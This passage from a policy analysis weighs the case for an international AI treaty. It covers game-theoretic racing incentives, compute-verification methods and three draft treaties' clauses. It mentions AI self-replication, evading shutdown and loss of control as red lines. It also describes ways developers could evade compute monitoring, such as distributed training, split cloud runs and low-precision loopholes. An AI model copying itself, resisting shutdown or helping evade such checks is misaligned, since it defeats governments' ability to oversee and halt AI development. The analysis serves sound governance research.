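If the first three premises are true, restraint is worth having and only a treaty can produce it. If the last two are also true, a treaty is achievable, so governments should start negotiating. The argument also has an unstated premise, that a treaty would do less harm than the dangers it reduces. Someone who rejects that premise could accept all five numbered ones and still oppose a treaty.

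### Irreversible harm

Some experts doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Fortune (2023) reported that two of the three researchers known as the "godfathers" of AI thought it could cause humanity's downfall. The third, Yann LeCun, has long argued that language models are far from human-level intelligence and that engineers will make advanced systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

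The first premise does not depend on AI escaping control, however. A pathogen that terrorists designed with AI's help would cross borders even if the AI did exactly what they asked. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports that almost no government disputes this danger, and calls loss of control the most debated of the extreme risks governments share. But a government that worries only about bioweapons could settle for compulsory tests and safeguards, so the case for a worldwide halt to training needs something closer to Scher's claim.

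Sceptics and campaigners disagree about the probability of catastrophe, but agreeing on a number would not settle the argument. If there were one chance in a thousand that AI would kill 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths, about a sixth of the number malaria causes each year. Some people would therefore worry more about delaying new medicines. Others would refuse to take such a chance on behalf of people who had not agreed to it. The IPU, the world organisation of national parliaments, calls the limit of acceptable risk a judgement about what a society will accept, which is a question of values.

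### Why each side races

Journalists have described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose countries A and B can each race or slow down, and every outcome has an illustrative score for how good it is for each country.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

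Now suppose a treaty requires both to slow down. Inspectors catch a country that cheats with probability p, and a country they catch loses F points, perhaps because others stop selling it chips. Racing against a country that complies now brings 4 − pF on average, while complying still brings 3. Cheating pays only if pF is less than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating and the penalty is 3 points, the scores become:

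| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 2.5, B gets 0 | A gets −0.5, B gets −0.5 |

Slowing down is now the better choice whatever the other country does. Good inspection can make up for weak penalties, and vice versa. If inspectors caught 90% of cheating, a penalty of just over 1.1 points would be enough, but if they caught only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points.

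A heavy penalty would be hard to impose on the United States or China. Quick inspection can still work without one, because a country that catches its rival cheating can start racing again, which cuts the rival's score from 4 to 1. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, the average score from cheating is 4 − 3p, which is less than the 3 from mutual compliance when p is more than a third. But a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by racing, so each would need some confidence in the other before the treaty began.

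The dilemma also depends on how many points each outcome is worth. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, which suggests that winning looks very valuable. If racing alone brings 10 points instead of 4, inspection without penalties deters cheating only if it catches nearly four cheats in five. But MIRI believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, and governments that agreed would have no reason to race. The dilemma is worst for governments that take the danger seriously but think they could win safely.

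Companies sometimes stop on their own, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, and governments can hold back their own companies. The US suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 lasted several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. But these interruptions were short enough for a leading company to absorb. PauseAI's claim concerns a long halt, and a country that stopped for a year could lose its lead and the time that lead gave it for safety work.

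### National laws, standards and promises

The word "only" is the weakest part of the third premise. The Global Call's own companion article, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, recommends a mix of binding and non-binding rules, though it says today's mostly national and voluntary measures are too fragmented.

National rules are becoming more alike without a treaty. GCSP points out that South Korea and China both use about 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a reference point for the most advanced systems, and that an American draft bill would set a comparable one. Several governments want dangerous capabilities tested before release, and GCSP suggests reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. It argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical steps. This is a good case for common standards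 on testing and reporting, which cost companies little. But these standards don't address the race between companies, because a company can report every incident on time and still develop models as fast as it can.

National enforcement is also uneven. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Nor does the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 require them to notify regulators. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more rules, but several agencies share the work, and many of its best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. Even if the US and China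 passed identical laws, neither would have much reason to trust the other's enforcement.

The simplest version of the joint pause proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* relies on public pressure alone to hold developers to their promise. A company that expects to gain a lot by breaking that promise might accept some bad publicity.

The strongest historical evidence against the third premise is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to observe 14 years before it became binding. But each could estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance with seismometers. Inspectors of AI would probably need to enter privately owned data centres, and a treaty with matching national laws would give them a legal right to do so, which a political promise does not. The third premise is therefore more convincing as the claim that lasting restraint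 requires inspection, and that inspection requires binding rules.

### Checking chips and software

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check. According to a brief for the UN (2025), it is possible, now or soon, to verify how much compute a country has, where it is and whether developers use it to train or run models. Verification is easier because a few companies own most of the compute.

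Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six ways to check compliance in large data centres:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The researchers concluded that each of the six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expected that states could evade the three technical methods until engineers had made substantial progress. The other three could be used sooner, but how well they work is unclear and depends partly on how many employees are willing to lie. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, which is reasonable given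 how much it could gain.

Training spread over many small sites is a harder problem. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen of these chips at peak speed would need two years to reach the limit. A hundred such clusters working together could reach it in about a week if the distance between them did not slow them down. The draft counts linked clusters as one, but inspectors would have to discover that they were linked.

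*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters on computers on different continents. Such a network has no single point that a regulator can switch off. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. The paper discusses the critic Mueller's objection that governing AI compute would require total control of distributed computing. It accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

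Ten billion parameters is still small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020. The objection is therefore weak against an agreement that lasts five or ten years but serious against one meant to last for generations. It is also a good reason not to postpone inspections, because they will probably never be as easy as they are now.

Rules about what a model does are harder to check than rules about how much compute went into it. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can confirm a model's score on a safety test, someone must still show that the score is related to the danger. The fourth premise is fairly strong for a compute limit and much weaker for most red lines. This dispute is almost entirely factual, and governments could narrow it by paying for trial inspections and inviting experts to try to cheat.

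### Whether the United States and China would agree

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This cautious position does not show that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

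The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties do not restrain determined states. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article attributes this low number more to American promises to defend allies than to the treaty, and argues that Washington could not offer China anything similar. It adds that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while other states are attacking with models that anyone can download.

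Four new nuclear states in more than fifty years is a better record than it sounds, since President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. But the comparison has limited value as an argument for or against an AI treaty, because a treaty between the United States and China would have more in common with the two-country test ban of 1974. A limit on future training would not require anyone to give up the defensive tools they already have, but it could not recall the hacking models already in circulation.

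The two governments have some common ground. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Global Call's organisers rightly argue that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, but the payoff table shows why a shared interest is not enough.

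A shock could change the politics quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led rivals to cooperate. In July 1963, nine months after the missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators needed less than two weeks to agree a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. If AI follows the same pattern, how much negotiators could agree after a crisis would depend on the drafts and inspection methods prepared now.

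The fifth premise is the least certain of the five because it includes the words "in time". It depends on when dangerous systems arrive, which nobody knows, and on whether a crisis comes first that is bad enough to change minds without doing permanent harm. The disagreement is also partly about values, since a president who calls AI "almost completely good" might expect the same dangers as the campaigners and still put American leadership first.

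### Conflict, concentrated power and frozen rules

Enforcing a treaty could itself be dangerous. MIRI's draft would bar countries outside the treaty from owning unsupervised AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Parties would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, each other's "reasonable measures" to prevent its development in those countries. The draft's notes compare a superintelligence built by a non-member with a mass thermonuclear exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. If the data centre belonged to a nuclear power, enforcement could start a nuclear war, a catastrophe of the kind the treaty is meant to prevent.

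Defenders can reply that rivalry without a treaty is dangerous too, since a government might sabotage or attack a rival it feared was about to gain a decisive advantage. Inspections could prevent some false alarms, and MIRI's draft includes a process for settling disputes before anyone acts. There is very little evidence about which danger is greater. Negotiators could avoid much of the risk by making the right to resume development the main remedy for cheating, as in the example without penalties, although this would not restrain countries that did not join.

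A treaty could also give too much power to whoever runs it. In MIRI's draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold 5 of the 15 seats on the agency's executive council. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets and centralise power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026), an adviser in Brazil's government, objects that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are already designing the institutions that would regulate them. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, proposed an international forum led by Washington that would make access to the technology depend on following its standards. Görgen fears that institutions created only by Washington and its allies would leave poorer countries to manage the consequences.

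The campaigners' best answer is that a few companies in two countries already have this power, and nobody outside them voted for it. An international agency would at least have written rules and many members. Whether it would be better depends partly on its design and partly on whether people would rather trust companies, their own governments or an international council.

The last worry is that negotiators will write weak rules too early and then be unable to change them. National governments now favour a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, and a treaty based on it would probably require only extra scrutiny above that level. Companies could then claim that governments had dealt with the problem. Negotiators can reduce this danger by putting the numbers in annexes that officials can revise. MIRI would let the agency's director-general change the compute limits at once in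 an emergency, with the executive council's approval needed after 30 days. But rules that are easy to tighten are also easy to loosen, and they give officials more power. Any treaty has to balance these dangers, and technical advice can't determine how much of each a country should accept.

### Which premises the rights coalitions need

Most of the rights coalitions' demands would stand even if the harms were reversible. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty system has a claim even if a court can later restore the benefits. The demands also depend little on competition between countries. A country can ban live facial recognition by its police without losing an advantage to its neighbours, and its own residents benefit at once. Competition matters more for labour standards and spyware exports, because a company may move to a country with weaker rules.

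The coalitions distrust voluntary commitments, so they need binding rules and a way to check compliance. But inspectors who count chips can't find out why a welfare office rejected a claim. That takes access to documents, a right to complain and independent courts. The coalitions can also start without the United States and China, because a rights treaty among willing countries protects people in each of them.

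The groups that called for a global moratorium in September 2026 have more to prove. To justify stopping frontier AI everywhere, they need nearly all of the safety campaigners' argument, including the claim that Washington and Beijing can agree. Their objections to surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated wealth do not depend on that claim, but those objections support regulation more directly than they support a worldwide halt.

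## From campaign demands to treaty clauses

Even if Washington and Beijing wanted a treaty, the frontier AI letters would not supply its text. An operative clause must specify whom it binds, what it covers, where the threshold lies, how parties check compliance and what follows a breach, and none of the letters comes close to doing so. The 2023 treaty letter contains no compute figure, the 2025 superintelligence statement does not specify whom it would bind, and the Global Call does not prescribe concrete action, as Datamation noted in *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*.

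People in or close to the campaigns have written three drafts that go much further. Two date from 2023 and one from 2025.

### Three drafts

Tolga Bilge, who organised the 2023 letter, also wrote the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a blueprint for a treaty among many states. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety*, it would set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and even it could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower limit is about a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the upper one is slightly above outside estimates for GPT-4. The letter left open whether its limit would apply to the joint laboratory, whereas the blueprint exempts the laboratory from the lower limit but not the upper one. The review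 does not cover penalties or withdrawal.

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil drew on Bilge's blueprint to draft a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Any state could join. Each party would prohibit AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the moratorium threshold, each party would require developers to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits. The 10²¹ figure that the 2025 review gives for this draft is the lower threshold, not the level at which the ban starts.

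The draft would require parties to report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but it gives no number for "large". It creates no inspection body, though parties would promise to negotiate in good faith about an agency and about letting in independent investigators. "Advanced hardware" means chips that can build a system above the Danger Threshold, which is so low that a top gaming graphics card from 2023 could reach it in about five months of continuous use. It is therefore unclear whether governments would have to report places with many gaming computers, such as internet cafés.

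There is no article on penalties either. Parties would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto, and would settle disputes by peaceful means. A state could leave on six months' notice, under the same "supreme interests" rule as in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. That is short notice for a limit on training, because a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. A government could spend the notice period preparing and start the forbidden run on the day it left.

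The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states ratified it. This makes it easy to bring into force, but the first two states could be ones with no AI companies, and their ratifications would give the United States and China no assurance about each other.

The most detailed draft is from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the superintelligence statement and its two conditions, and offers its text as an example of what such a prohibition could look like in practice. An earlier version with notes is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters describe themselves there as "not well-versed in international law" and call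 the text an illustration.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Parties would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to those chips.

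Sixteen H100s at peak speed pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a run that requires approval under the training rule could take place on chips that the chip rule leaves unmonitored.

The coalition would first use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against violators and states that stay out, and could escalate to disrupting the dangerous project. The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist and propose a staged start with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections could leak secrets.

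### Which demands became clauses

The table sorts the main demands by whether the drafters wrote an operative clause, mentioned the subject in general terms or omitted it. The TAISC column follows the 2025 review, and a dash marks a demand the review does not cover.

| Demand | TAISC (2023) | Compute cap treaty (2023) | MIRI agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling compute threshold | Operative: limits at 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Operative: ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with yearly reviews | Operative: ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, adjustable later |
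| Compliance commission | Operative: a new commission | General: a duty to negotiate an agency | Operative: an agency with an executive council |
| Joint safety laboratory | Operative: sole developer above 10²³ FLOP | General: a research task for the future agency | General: a possible condition for lifting the limits |
| Access to safe models through APIs | – | General: parties will work to share AI's benefits | General: current AI stays available; members may get access to computing |
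| Ban on self-replication | – | Omitted, except for a vague catch-all | Omitted |
| Ban on evading shutdown | – | Omitted; governments must be able to halt training | Omitted |
| Superintelligence banned until conditions are met | – | Operative ban; the condition lifts a different rule | Operative ban; conditions are only suggestions |

MIRI's draft has the most developed version of the compliance commission. Under *Article III*, as published on the book's website, parties would fund the agency through compulsory contributions based on the UN's scale, with a floor and a ceiling. Compulsory funding matters because an agency that relies on donations can lose its inspectors when a large donor withdraws its money in a dispute. On the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States and China together pay about 42% of the budget, so unless the ceiling were low, the two countries with the most data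 centres to inspect would still be the agency's main source of money.

The council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on proposed changes and, if that failed, decide by simple majority. The annotated version gives the council 15 members, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. In the November 2025 version, they are the only initial members, so a majority would require both their votes. Each would then have a veto, which makes the agreement easier for them to accept but lets either block a stricter limit.

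The drafters disagree most about the joint laboratory. Bilge makes it the only place where large models can be built. Scher and colleagues would put a globally monitored project near the end of the halt, as one sign that it was safe to resume. Miotti and Wasil would have the future agency research "highly powerful" systems, but their treaty also requires parties to prohibit possession of any system above the Moratorium Threshold, with no exception for the agency. The agency's researchers would therefore be breaking the law in any host country that had joined the treaty.

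Of the letter's four elements, access to safe models has made the least progress towards treaty text. Miotti and Wasil's draft would oblige parties to work in good faith on measures for distributing AI's benefits, but it mentions APIs only as something a government must be able to cut off in an emergency. Scher and colleagues' draft would leave existing models in use and offer members access to computing for permitted purposes. Neither draft guarantees access to models, which a smaller country would need before giving up its own development. A clause that did so would have to list the models, set a price and stop a host government from unilaterally suspending another party's access.

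### From one sentence to an article

Drafters have worked most on the demand for a falling compute threshold. The signers of the 2023 letter asked for international limits on training compute, with "a procedure to lower these over time" as algorithms improve.

Under Article II of Miotti and Wasil's draft, each party "undertakes to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold. Another paragraph sets this threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Article III requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Article IV of MIRI's annotated draft addresses the same subject differently.

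| What the letter left open | Miotti and Wasil | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Does crossing the threshold bring a ban or extra duties? | Duties from 10²¹ FLOP, a ban from 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring from 10²², a ban from 10²⁴ |
| Which acts does the ban cover? | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing and using | New training |
| What happens to existing models? | Those above the limit become illegal | They stay in use |
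| Who can change the limit? | A yearly conference reviews it; a future agency adjusts it | The agency, subject to its executive council |
| Can anyone get an exception? | No | Yes, by a two-thirds vote of the council |
| What keeps better algorithms from weakening the limit? | Lowering the limit | Lowering the limit if necessary, and banning the research |
| How do inspectors find the computing? | Governments report large concentrations of chips | Agencies search for chips and track new ones |

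The most consequential choice in these proposals may be which activities to ban. Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession and use would have made GPT-4 illegal in each party's territory as soon as the treaty took effect there. Today the same rule would cover DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Anyone can download these models, so governments would have to find copies on private computers. People who signed the letter to stop the next generation of AI had not clearly agreed to a ban on existing models. Scher and colleagues ban only new training, so people could keep using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B but could not lawfully train replacements at the same scale.

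Definitions can undo a limit as well as extend it. Article I of the compute cap treaty counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because it is faster. A company that read the article literally could train far past 10²⁴ FLOP and claim that hardly any of it counted. Negotiators could fix this by adding a conversion rate for lower-precision operations.

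The draft is also unclear about which compute counts. Article II refers to the compute "required to develop" a system, but a wasteful developer might use twice that amount, and an inspector would have no way to calculate the required amount. The article does not specify whether to include failed experiments, later rounds of training, or the compute a larger model used to produce training examples. When Wasil posted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* online, he asked for follow-up work to describe the compute limits in more detail.

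The letter's procedure for lowering the limit is incomplete. Under general treaty law, a conference's review of a number does not by itself change that number for states that object. Miotti and Wasil would let their proposed agency adjust both thresholds, which would solve the problem once the agency existed, but they include no voting rule. A yearly meeting may also be too slow. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work on compute thresholds the 2025 review cites, would revise them as often as "every couple of months".

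MIRI's drafters thought that repeatedly lowering the compute limit would not be enough. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is slower than the sixfold central estimate that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that even at this pace, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that inspecting them would be morally undesirable, if it were possible at all. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. A review conference could not respond to such a jump if a company kept it secret.

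Their answer is to stop the research as well. *Article VIII* of the annotated draft restricts four kinds:

- better or more efficient methods for making frontier models
- ways to spread training over many sites or run it on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in making AI chips

To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would confirm that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. No signer of the 2023 letter agreed to anything like this. Read literally, the third item would cover a logician working on the rule-based programs of the 1980s, although the drafters say they want the restrictions to be narrow.

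Anyone who wants a long halt will still find the argument for restricting research hard to avoid. If algorithms keep improving, the compute limit has to keep falling, and inspectors have to check ever smaller computers. If governments restrict the research instead, they have to supervise scientists. A five-year treaty could probably do without either measure, so negotiators have good reason to settle its duration before they write the compute article.

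### Banning something before anyone has built it

A ban on superintelligence cannot wait for a finished system to test. The drafters dealt with this problem in two ways.

Miotti and Wasil would prohibit AGI and superintelligence by name, in addition to limiting compute. They define AGI as AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". By 2026, a lawyer could argue that chatbots in daily use already met this definition, and a developer could reply that its model still fails at some task that any adult can do. Because both arguments would be plausible, the definition is a poor basis for a clause enforced through criminal law.

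Article II of MIRI's annotated draft defines superintelligence by whether a system could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This states the drafters' fear clearly, but no inspector could test for it. The draft therefore has parties presume that a developer who trains a model above the limits without the agency's authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector has to prove only the size of the run and the missing permission. This turns the campaign's demand into something a government can establish in advance, but it works only if superintelligence requires large training runs.

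Neither draft handles the conditions for lifting the ban well. Under Article VI of the compute cap treaty, the Moratorium Threshold may be lifted if the agency acquires compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely. But Article II's separate ban on AGI and superintelligence has no such provision. If the threshold were lifted, developers could train models of any size but still couldn't build AGI or superintelligence, which the drafters surely didn't intend.

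Scher and colleagues list conditions that parties might adopt:

- a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend)
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a globally monitored development project

The list leaves the exact details open. Its second condition resembles the statement's "broad scientific consensus", but the list includes nothing like the statement's demand for public support. An official could at least check the first condition, since years of published results are easier to assess than a prediction that future developers will behave safely.

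One argument for the vagueness is that conditions fixed in 2025 might require the wrong evidence in 2045, while a standing council could judge safety methods that nobody has yet invented. But the council would initially consist of the two governments with the most to gain from resuming first, and the list does not require them to consult anyone else.

### Why a rule about behaviour is harder

None of the clauses described here bans self-replication or evading shutdown, though both appear on the Global Call's website. The closest is Miotti and Wasil's catch-all, which prohibits other "highly dangerous" systems without giving criteria for identifying them. Their Article IV requires each government to have a plan for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from use, and to test it regularly. No campaign letter had asked for these drills, which are easy to verify because observers can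 attend. They test whether officials can carry out a shutdown, but not whether a system would resist it.

Drafting the missing article shows the difficulty. It might require each party to prohibit any AI system that can break the narrow rule on self-replication discussed earlier, by copying its model to outside computers without a named person's approval. This clause binds states and describes an identifiable act, so it passes the first two questions. The difficulty is the word "can", because a system might succeed only once in a thousand attempts, only with a tool that the tester did not provide, or only after a hacker has removed its safeguards.

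If testers try 100 times and the system never succeeds, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts without a success, and people may send a popular model more requests than that in a day. Even then, the result would hold only for the conditions tested. The weapons negotiators, who took three years to reach a working definition, faced a similar problem with software that behaves differently on different missions.

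A compute limit avoids these problems. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second do about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in ten days, which is legal under both the compute cap treaty and MIRI's agreement if the developer meets the conditions. By twelve days, the run has passed 10²⁴ FLOP and is illegal. Both sides can calculate this before the run begins and get the same answer. The 2025 review quotes researchers who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that inspectors can find it, governments can deny people access to it, and anyone can count it. Inspectors can also examine a computer's operations per second, its memory and its connections to other machines, according to the UN brief, whereas a model's disposition to copy itself has no such physical trace.

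A compute limit also takes effect earlier than a limit on behaviour, because inspectors can test behaviour only once they have a working system, and the test itself may be dangerous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can combine a broad ban with limits that inspectors can measure. It bans toxic chemicals whenever someone intends them as weapons, and because this rule depends on purpose, it covers substances nobody has invented yet. It also lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can track. An AI treaty could likewise ban uncontrolled replication broadly, while inspectors enforce compute limits and a few agreed tests every week. MIRI's presumption already works somewhat like this for superintelligence. Companies would dislike the broad ban because they could breach it without exceeding any numerical limit, but chemical manufacturers have operated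 under the same arrangement since 1997.

### What compute leaves out

A compute limit is easy to enforce because it regulates a proxy for what campaigners worry about. Such a rule fails wherever the proxy doesn't match the lawmakers' purpose. The Institute for Law & AI calls this danger "governance misspecification" in an abstract on its page *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance*, and discusses compute thresholds as an example.

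Compute thresholds can miss dangerous small models with specialised training. A system trained on genetic data could help design a pathogen, yet need much less training compute than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order allowed for this by requiring reports on models trained mainly on biological data from 10²³ FLOP, compared with 10²⁶ for most other models. Neither Miotti and Wasil's ban nor MIRI's has a lower threshold of this kind. MIRI's council could also grant medical technology a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so an exception written for cancer research could let such a model through.

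The second gap concerns what happens after training. The 2025 review notes that researchers disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also later improvements and the computing that a model uses while it works. Models that "reason" for longer before they answer get better results from the same training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could weaken their agreement. They add that if a company had already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would need more invasive measures to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Companies now use their models for a good deal of their own engineering, so the assumption that no such AI has been trained is shakier than when the draft appeared in 2025.

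A compute limit also blocks large models that pose no danger. Scher and colleagues would let two-thirds of the council authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. This is sensible, but a council of governments would then have to judge the danger in each case, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. A compute limit does not address the smaller harms that concern rights groups. Those harms need clauses like the Council of Europe's on remedies.

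The alternatives to compute also have defects. According to the 2025 review, the number of parameters tends to rise with compute but is harder to monitor, a model's design is difficult to quantify, and no standard measure exists for the quality of its training data. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role of training compute. This division does limited damage to the three drafts, because many of those who distrust compute as a measure of danger still accept it as a quick first filter for deciding which models need extensive testing.

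In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues (2026) base their thresholds for cyberattacks and biological misuse on expected harm, considering how that harm could occur and how a developer releases the model. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed rate of AI progress instead. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence.

Expected harm is a better guide to danger than compute, but a treaty based on it would be much easier to dispute. Suppose the parties ban the release of any model expected to cause more than 500 deaths a year. American evaluators estimate that a Chinese model raises the annual chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Chinese evaluators estimate an increase of 0.01 points, or 100 expected deaths. The model would be banned under the American estimate but not the Chinese one.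 Both teams may be honest, and no inspection could settle the disagreement.

National regulators can live with such disputes because a court or a minister eventually settles them. Rival states may have nobody to do so, which is the strongest reason to begin with compute. Under Miotti and Wasil's Article II, the thresholds are "initially" based on compute, so the parties could later switch to a better measure without negotiating a new treaty, provided they first agreed on who could make the change.

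## What states had agreed by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* left the drafting to states but asked them to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Governments signed several declarations about frontier AI that year but had not opened treaty negotiations by the third week of November.

### What would count

The organisers' main demand is an agreement on red lines with robust enforcement. Their smaller step is a UN resolution or ministerial statement that opens the way to negotiations. Four kinds of result are relevant:

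1. A treaty that prohibits named uses or behaviours of AI, even if it is not yet in force.
2. A negotiating mandate for such a treaty.
3. A political agreement in which states name things they will all forbid.
4. An international institution with the authority and means to verify what states and companies do.

A treaty or a political agreement would meet the main demand once states enforced it, and a mandate would be enough for the smaller step. An institution alone would meet neither, because inspectors need a rule to check compliance with. It would, however, save later negotiators years of work.

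### New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, but it relies on voluntary cooperation and prohibits nothing. The campaign held a workshop in Delhi during the summit. The progress listed on its website, which runs up to July, does not include any state endorsing a red line at the summit.

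The organisers also had plans for two UN bodies that the General Assembly had created in August 2025, a month before the Global Call appeared. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel covers only non-military AI. Its reports may inform policy, for example by describing where a red line might lie, but they may not prescribe policy, so the panel cannot set red lines itself.

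The campaign wanted the panel to publish a brief on clear and verifiable red lines. The panel's first brief, on 21 September, covered AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). In its second, on 22 November, the panel advised countries that they can benefit from AI without building frontier models, for example by adapting open models to local needs, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This indirectly helps the case for a treaty, because a country that does not need its own frontier model loses little by agreeing not to build one.

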